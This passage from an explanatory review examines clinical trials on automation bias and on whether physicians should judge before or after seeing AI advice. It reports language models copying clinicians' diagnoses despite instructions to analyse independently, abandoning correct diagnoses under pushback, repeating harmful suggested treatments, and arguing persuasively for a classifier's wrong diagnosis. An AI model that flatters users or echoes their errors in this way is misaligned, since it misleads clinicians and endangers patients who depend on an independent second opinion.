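Text is also harder to score than a number. A model's answer might put the right diagnosis third, support it with one false statement and recommend a sensible test. A doctor who adopts the test but not the diagnosis has followed only part of the advice, and weight of advice can't be calculated without numerical estimates. Researchers mostly grade the doctor's answer with a marking scheme instead, as in an exam, but the total mark can rise even if the advice made part of the answer worse.

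### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two orders with a language model. The trial recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

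The adviser was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group of physicians pasted the case into it and could read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or medical reference works. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and either kept or revised their answers. The model also produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the physician's, which appeared automatically for those who answered first and was optional for the others.

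Two physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen marks were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence, and four were for the final diagnosis and next steps.

| | Model first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, scores were 3.0 percentage points higher when the model answered first than when the physician did. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 1.7-point advantage for the physician answering first to a 7.6-point advantage for the model answering first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Still, the interval makes a large advantage from the physician answering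 first unlikely, at least on cases like these.

The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval from 1.1 to 16) on the four marks for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This result is less secure than it looks because it was one of several secondary comparisons and came from a simple test that apparently treated every case as independent, although each physician contributed several. The researchers also assigned everyone in a session, up to five people, to the same order, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely.

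Physicians scored 75% without the model, based on the physician-first group's first answers. That group's rise to 82% therefore includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. The model-first group also scored above 75%, and that difference does not have this problem because it compares one answer each from different physicians.

The trial provides little evidence about deference. In the physician-first group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician read the model's analysis and fell in 12, usually by one mark. Those 12 cases are the nearest equivalent to overturned correct decisions. The model-first group has no such count because its physicians recorded no answers before seeing the analysis. There are also no separate results for cases where the model was wrong. On its own the model scored 87% (the abstract gives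 90%), about the same as the physicians who used it, so following it closely would usually have raised a physician's score.

Answering first did not make these physicians ignore the advice, although it seems to have had that effect on the veterinary radiologists. Fourteen of the 43 physicians gave the model only the case and their answers, but all 14 changed something after reading its reply.

### When the model has read the clinician's answer

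In the physician-first group, the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not. Everett and colleagues took 29 of its analyses from each group and checked whether they contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This was true of 3% of the analyses when the model had received only the case, and 48% when it had also received the physician's answers. Complete overlap in the next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

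This analysis was unplanned and sampled only two of the six cases, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to be an accident of sampling. The two groups received different advice because the model repeated more of the physician-first group's own ideas. If that group did do worse on final diagnoses and next steps, the reason may be that the model had less to add, not that the physicians resisted its advice.

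Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect without any physicians present. They took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave them to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much intermediate reasoning the model generated before answering. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

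- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps.
- It received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly propose, some of them harmful.

In the second and third conditions, the instructions told the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. Even so, the proportion of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had read that list.

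With the expert's input, the models included the correct diagnosis in their answers 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and every configuration improved. But the input contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could have improved just by copying it. Such an improvement would also do little to help a clinician who has already thought of the right disease.

A second opinion matters most when the clinician has missed the diagnosis. When models read a clinician's answer that missed it, they gave the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the most resistant configuration, which used Gemini 3 Pro, lost none. GPT-5 without intermediate reasoning fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, so reading the clinician's answer first would have led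 it to mention the correct diagnosis to 104 fewer of every 1,000 clinicians who had missed it. With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost only 1.7 to 4.4 points, but extra reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures may not match what happens in a clinic. The faulty list was an expert's list with one item removed, whereas a doctor who misses a diagnosis may have misunderstood the whole case. Some models may also have been trained on the published cases, which would probably have made them harder to mislead. As a check, Lopez and colleagues showed GPT-4o answers that physicians had written in the earlier trial. The share of its analyses with at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

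A model's agreement is also less informative when the model copies the clinician's diagnosis. Suppose that a model working alone names her leading diagnosis in 90% of cases where she is right and 30% of cases where she is wrong. Its agreement then triples the odds that she is right, which should raise her confidence from 60%, for example, to about 82%. Now suppose that the model copies her in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It then agrees in 95% of cases where she is right and 65% of cases where she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence from 60% to only about 69%. She cannot tell which kind of model she is using, because a copied diagnosis appears as part of the model's own analysis.

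The models also repeated the inexperienced doctor's suggestions for treatment and tests. Clinicians rated how badly each of these suggested steps could harm the patient. Across the configurations, an average of 32.1% of the steps that could lead to death reappeared in at least one of the 20 answers, and 5.3% reappeared in more than half. The doctor's input did not cause all of this repetition. Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but it would probably have suggested many of them anyway, because adding the faulty input raised its average overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point.

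#### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can also argue with a language model after it has answered. Lopez and colleagues simulated this by asking each model for a final diagnosis and then presenting an argument against it. The argument favoured the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and a plausible alternative if it was right.

| Model | Changed to the correct diagnosis when wrong | Changed to a wrong diagnosis when right |
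|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to almost any argument, so it would nearly always have agreed with a doctor who defended her mistake. The reasoning models rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they also rejected most valid corrections. If Dr Rees pointed out the weight loss to such a model, it might well repeat that Mrs Ward had irritable bowel syndrome.

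#### Keeping the second opinion independent

Telling the model that the clinician is unsure reduces the problem. Lopez and colleagues added a statement of low confidence to the clinician's input for three models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, this closed the gap in how often the correct diagnosis appeared after faulty input, without removing the benefit of expert input. But a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to add such a statement, so it would help in these cases only if the software added it for everyone.

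For models that conform easily, they also recommend getting the model's list of diagnoses before entering one's own reasoning. If the clinician reads that list straight away, she is following the model-first order. Software could instead send the model only the case, store its analysis, and display it once the clinician has recorded her judgement, so that neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. No trial described here tested this arrangement, and the physician-first group in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not have it.

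Even this separation would be incomplete in practice, because someone has to describe the patient to the model, whereas in these experiments it received a complete, fixed text. If Dr Rees writes the summary and leaves out the weight loss because he considers it unimportant, his judgement has already shaped the model's answer. The consultation program tested by Cusacovich and colleagues similarly depended on what the doctor had asked.

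### Primary care doctors and skin disease

An experiment on skin disease avoids this problem, because the diagnostic program saw only a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article about the research, reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The lead researcher adds that physicians' deference was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first.

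The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs each and asked for their three most likely diagnoses. An image classifier supplied a diagnosis for each photograph and was correct about 79% of the time. Physicians saw this diagnosis alone, with a heat map of the image, with similar images, or with an explanation in which the language model GPT-4V argued for the classifier's diagnosis.

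In four of the eight experimental conditions, physicians answered with the AI's output on the screen, then reconsidered with it hidden. In the other four, they answered alone, then again with the output. All the physicians had two attempts and the same information by the end, so neither order had the advantage of a second look, which complicates many sequential studies.

The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final answers. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other.

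The evidence of deference comes from a different measure. Xu and colleagues called a participant "deferential" if they were correct only on photographs that the AI had also diagnosed correctly. Among physicians who received the written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. That was the largest increase for any type of explanation, but the main text reports no significance test for it. With 153 physicians in eight conditions, each condition had about 19 people, so the difference is about four physicians.

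The definition can also count physicians as deferential when they simply found the photographs hard. Working alone, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for only 11.5% of photographs. Each physician saw two or three photographs that the AI had misdiagnosed. If those were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the AI would have had about a three in four chance of getting them all wrong and being counted as deferential. The photographs were equally hard in both orders, so the label may still reflect a real effect of order, but it is a very noisy measure with so few people.

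For the same reason, the study is weak evidence that physicians resist bad advice. Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI diagnoses hardly affected physicians' accuracy, and the Columbia article describes clinical experience as a firewall. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could change, as with the mammogram readers faced with false alarms.

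A parallel experiment with 623 members of the public was a better test of whether written reasons persuade. Participants tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles and were right about 70% of the time on their own. A correct AI diagnosis raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with one from the language model. A wrong diagnosis lowered it by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one, a statistically significant difference. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model supported the error by describing the mole's two halves as mismatched. Physicians gained slightly less from the written explanations than from the diagnosis alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

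Xu and colleagues call their findings on order "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe similarly suggests asking users for a hypothesis before showing them other possibilities. The recommendation may be right, but the data do not justify calling the evidence clear.

### Changed answers and planted errors

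Two other trials show that physicians change their decisions after reading a model's advice and that wrong advice makes their decisions worse. Neither trial varied the timing of the advice.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing a recent episode of breathlessness and fatigue that might have been caused by a heart problem. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read prepared advice from GPT-4 or asked it questions, and could then change their answer. The researchers scored the answers against published evidence and guidelines.

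The study randomly assigned half of the physicians to see a white male patient and the other half a Black female patient. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. Much of the gain came from the first question, where only 12% of physicians initially chose to give aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department, while most chose an urgent stress test within a few days.

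Goh and colleagues contrast this willingness to change with anchoring on an initial decision. The physicians were clearly not fixed on their first answers, but they may still have been partly anchored to them. As in the QCancer experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the trial cannot show whether the order mattered. It also used a single patient and had no group that reconsidered without advice.

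By May 2024, the same model sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. If the researchers had used that version, it could have confirmed the mistake that 62% of the physicians had already made, and answering first would not have alerted them to it.

Some physicians also revealed their own view when they questioned the model. One said that a particular drug was unsuitable, gave a reason and asked whether that was correct. A model that tends to agree with its users might simply confirm the physician's view. A hospital that lets doctors converse freely with a model therefore cannot assume that the model's second opinion is independent, even if no form sends the model the doctor's first answer.

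The other trial did include misleading advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

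Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered the overall score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

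The physicians thus showed automation bias despite their training. The study had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the training helped. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, no participants worked without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the lost benefit of correct ones.

The physicians also chose whether and when to read a recommendation. A low score could therefore come from a physician who read it before thinking about the case, or from one who reached the right diagnosis and abandoned it after reading the advice. Recording when each physician opened the advice would distinguish these two possibilities, but it would not show the effect of timing, because physicians probably look sooner at the cases they find hardest.

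## Costs of asking for a judgement first, and the alternatives

An experimenter can easily hide an estimate until a doctor has answered. A clinic that wants doctors to judge first has to build that step into the record system and fit it into appointments that already run late. Less demanding measures keep the existing sequence or hide only some of the advice. Some have reduced errors in experiments, but none of those experiments included a group that judged first.

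### What the clinic has to set up

Dr Rees would have to record his first judgement in the same terms as the calculator's output. If he writes only "low risk" and the calculator then displays 1%, no one can tell how far apart the two estimates are. He should also record what he intends to do, because GPs in the QCancer experiments changed their risk estimates far more than their referral decisions.

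The software has to calculate the estimate without displaying it anywhere the clinician might see it before giving a judgement. The clinician then needs a chance to revise that judgement after seeing the estimate, and the procedure should probably require a second answer. The veterinary radiologists, who could leave their first answers as they were, hardly ever changed them.

The clinic also needs to log the doctor's answers before and after seeing the estimate, the estimate itself, the time of each, and the data the calculator used. Without that data, nobody reviewing Mrs Ward's case could discover that the calculation left out her weight loss. Once diagnoses are known, the clinic can use the log to count how often doctors abandoned a correct decision and how often they corrected a wrong one. To compare the two orders, the clinic would also have to show some doctors the estimate from the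 start.

Doctors may dislike having their first judgements logged. If a GP estimates a 7% risk of cancer, sees the algorithm's estimate of 1% and sends home a patient who has cancer, the log is proof that she once suspected it. But the log might also protect her if she rejects the advice. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites an experiment in which lay people judged a physician in a fictitious malpractice case for disagreeing with correct AI advice. They were harsher if the physician had read the scan only once, with the advice, than if the physician had read it first without the advice and then again with it.

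### Where the procedure fails

A doctor in a hurry can type any number to make the estimate appear, in which case the step takes time without protecting anyone. There is little direct evidence of how often this would happen, but results from electronic prescribing suggest it is a risk. *Implementation and Evaluation of Two Nudges in a Hospital's Electronic Prescribing System* tested two messages meant to steer prescribers towards a cheaper drug, and neither worked. One possible explanation given in the paper is that prescribers tired of alerts tick the box without reading the message.

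A clinic could check its log for risk estimates that doctors enter without assessing the patient. A doctor who enters 3% for nearly every patient within two seconds is not making a judgement. Response times are harder to interpret for a more careful doctor, because a quick answer may come from experience and a slow one from an interruption.

Alerts cause a different problem, because they are most useful when the doctor has not thought of the disease. Suppose the software prompts Dr Rees to estimate the likelihood of bowel cancer, but only for patients whose calculated risk is above 3%. He will soon learn that a prompt means the risk is high, so the prompt itself will alert him before he gives his estimate. To avoid this, the software would also have to prompt him about patients at low risk, and about every cancer it covers, which few GPs would put up with for long.

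Clinicians also need some advice before they have formed a judgement to record. Cusacovich and colleagues tested a program that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. Asking for a diagnosis at that point would interrupt the consultation, and holding the advice back until the end would make the suggested questions useless.

Finally, the estimate may already be in the record. If Mrs Ward comes back after six weeks, her notes will contain the earlier 1%, and a colleague may have quoted it in a letter, so Dr Rees may remember the old estimate even if the new one is hidden. Colour coding can also reveal a result. At the Danish eye department studied by Bach and colleagues, the software shows ten plain photographs of a patient's eyes, then the same ten with the AI's marks. But the thumbnails have green, yellow or red edges depending on how many lesions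 the AI found, and some doctors used them for a quick overview.

### Objections from ophthalmologists

When the software labelled every image green, the doctors spent roughly 5 seconds on each instead of 15. With ten images per patient, that saves about 100 seconds per patient, or 50 minutes for 30 patients. The department has to finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images, because patients wait at the hospital for their results. But the software checks for only two signs of diabetic eye disease, and one doctor recalled that it had given a green label to an image with a large tumour.

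Bach and colleagues then showed six ophthalmologists, five of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, a prototype that hid the AI's output until they had entered a diagnosis. What happened next depended on both assessments:

- If the doctor had found an abnormality, she had to write down her reasons before learning whether the AI agreed.
- If she had found nothing but the AI had, the software displayed its finding.
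- If neither had found anything, a banner told her that the AI had found no lesions.

Three of the six could not imagine the procedure making their diagnoses more accurate. The other three were convinced that it would, but that it would also slow them down. One of them called it "the optimal way to do it" if she had all the time in the world. She said that seeing the AI's answer from the start would let her take a shortcut through the images, while without it she would have to analyse every image as new.

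The doctors also resisted having to write down their reasons, because they already describe abnormalities in the patient's record. Four of the six thought the second feature, a warning about something they had missed, would help most. But most also felt that the software would be checking their work, whereas they were used to checking its work. Some welcomed this. Others, including one who compared it to a janitor lecturing an executive, did not trust the program enough because it often mistook harmless pigment for disease.

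Four doctors did not mind losing the colours, mainly because they ignored the AI or looked at the plain photographs first. If their accounts are accurate, the sequential order would not inconvenience them and would change little. But one of the four had said in the earlier interviews that he went through the images quickly when all were green, so doctors' own accounts are a poor guide to whether they need the procedure.

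The researchers collected opinions in interviews but did not measure anyone's accuracy with the prototype. The banner should be tested before a hospital copies it. It was included because doctors found agreement comforting, but it would equally comfort a doctor who had overlooked a tumour if the software could not detect tumours.

Bach and colleagues suggest turning such measures on periodically instead of for every patient. A clinic could, for example, ask for a first judgement in one consultation in ten. This would take far less time and still produce a log of doctors' unaided judgements, but it would leave the other nine patients unprotected unless doctors kept judging first without being asked. The researchers cite studies in which the effects of training against bias lasted up to eight weeks, but note that evidence of lasting effects is scarce.

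### What patients prefer

Members of the public seem to like doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports two experiments in which people in Germany, mostly young part-time students with jobs, imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, 489 participants read about a doctor who used either no AI, an AI that highlighted features in the images, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis. They trusted the doctor's decisions least when the AI had suggested a diagnosis.

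The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied the order. The table gives average trust in the doctor's decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Doctor used it while assessing the patient | Doctor assessed the patient first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Without any AI, the average was 5.17. Having the doctor judge first raised trust by about half a point when the AI suggested a diagnosis, and made no difference when it only highlighted features. One of the four visits involved predicting a patient's future risk, and the pattern did not differ detectably between visits. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less. It was 5.38 when the doctor used the suggested diagnosis during the assessment and 5.67 when the doctor judged first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

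In the stories where the doctor judged first, she also told the patient her assessment before looking at the AI's. The gain in trust may therefore come partly from hearing the doctor's own view first. One participant said the AI's finding was reassuring only because the doctors had already stated their diagnosis. If Dr Rees types his estimate into a box that Mrs Ward can't see, she may not trust him any more than before.

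Trust is also a poor measure of safety. The participants never learned whether the AI was right, and many expected an independent first judgement to prevent errors. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people made more errors after wrong advice when they judged first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own. A hospital that advertised such a procedure might reassure patients without making them safer.

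### Hiding advice that is likely to mislead

If software could identify its wrong estimates, it could hide them without changing when clinicians see the rest. A 2023 crossover experiment investigated in which cases hiding estimates would help. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 MRI scans for a torn knee ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without it, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4% and cut the average reading time from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds.

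The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. In those, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time on their own and 67% of the time with its diagnosis. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 132 of the 8,000 aided readings. These changes accounted for nearly half of all the errors that remained. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them.

The researchers then looked for the range of AI scores in which the AI's diagnosis was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They estimated that hiding the diagnosis in that range would reduce misleading events by 41.7%. But no clinician used the modified program. Instead, the researchers took each clinician's unaided answers for the scans where the program would have hidden the diagnosis, and the aided answers for the rest. They also used the same readings to choose the range and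 to estimate its benefit, which tends to make a rule look better than it would on new patients.

The calculation assumes that clinicians who know an AI has withheld its opinion decide as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested that assumption with 259 American inpatient clinicians. They judged written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. For each possible cause, they decided whether to give the standard treatment.

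All 259 clinicians judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For 125 of them, the AI displayed a score for every condition. For the other 134, it withheld all its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and instead displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI withheld its prediction from the second group.

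| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, despite what they had confirmed. The scores shown for the patient's other conditions may also have drawn their attention away from the condition whose score was hidden. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so the small recovery in accuracy overstates the benefit of hiding predictions.

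Clinicians who had never used decision support in practice missed treatments 13 percentage points more often when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. The difference was 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support. This suggests experience might help, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group contained more men, older clinicians and physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the differences from the unaided decisions, though not to the difference between the two groups with AI.

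The experiment's design also favoured the method, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Real software would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would show some confident mistakes and hide some correct predictions that clinicians needed. Mrs Ward's calculator has no basis for treating its 1% estimate as uncertain, because her coded record doesn't include her weight loss.

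The result also matters for the sequential order, where clinicians make their first judgement knowing that the software has produced a risk estimate they can't see. But they expect to see it shortly, and no other scores are on the screen, so their first judgements may not be impaired in the same way.

### Warning labels on the advice

Software can also keep all its advice visible and show the clinician how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 whenever they wished. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

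One group in the trial also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it can be wrong. The second was a traffic light showing a confidence rating for the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rated the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three ratings showed complete confidence.

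Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives one score for all six cases, so it is unclear whether the cues made physicians reject bad advice, accept good advice or simply think harder. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the benefit in those cases was about 15 points. In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the average score by 14.0 points. The cues might therefore undo about half of that harm, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

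Planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than natural ones. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also written the recommendations. There was no reason to expect it to make the same errors that the researchers had inserted, but it might well give a high confidence rating to a mistake of its own. If the other two raters made the same mistake, a green light would make the wrong advice more persuasive.

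A risk calculator could carry a simpler label listing the information it lacked. "Weight loss: not recorded" beside the 1% estimate would point Dr Rees directly to the error, whether he saw the estimate before or after making his own judgement. None of these experiments tested such a label, and he might stop reading it after a few weeks, as he might with any other alert.

None of the measures described here was compared with the sequential order in a trial. Physicians in the trial of cues chose when to open the advice, so some may have made their own judgement first. To find out whether warning labels work better than the sequential order, researchers could add a group with labels to a trial of the two orders.

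### What regulators require

Regulators ask developers and hospitals to address automation bias, but this does not in itself require them to use a particular order. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, exempt software must let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, and it can do so whether it shows its output before or after they make their own judgement.

For software that analyses medical images, American device rules require the labelling to describe the intended reading protocol. A manufacturer may intend clinicians to use the software during their first reading of the images, or in a second reading after their own. The rules do not make one order compulsory for all such software.

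Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide not to follow it. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

Article 14 does not require clinicians to judge first either. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, published in August 2026, notes that there is no established or regulated standard for how clinicians should work with such software. A hospital could therefore show estimates from the start and still comply with Article 14, if its staff understood the calculator's limits and felt free to overrule it. Requiring a first judgement would not be enough by itself, because it does not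 teach staff those limits.
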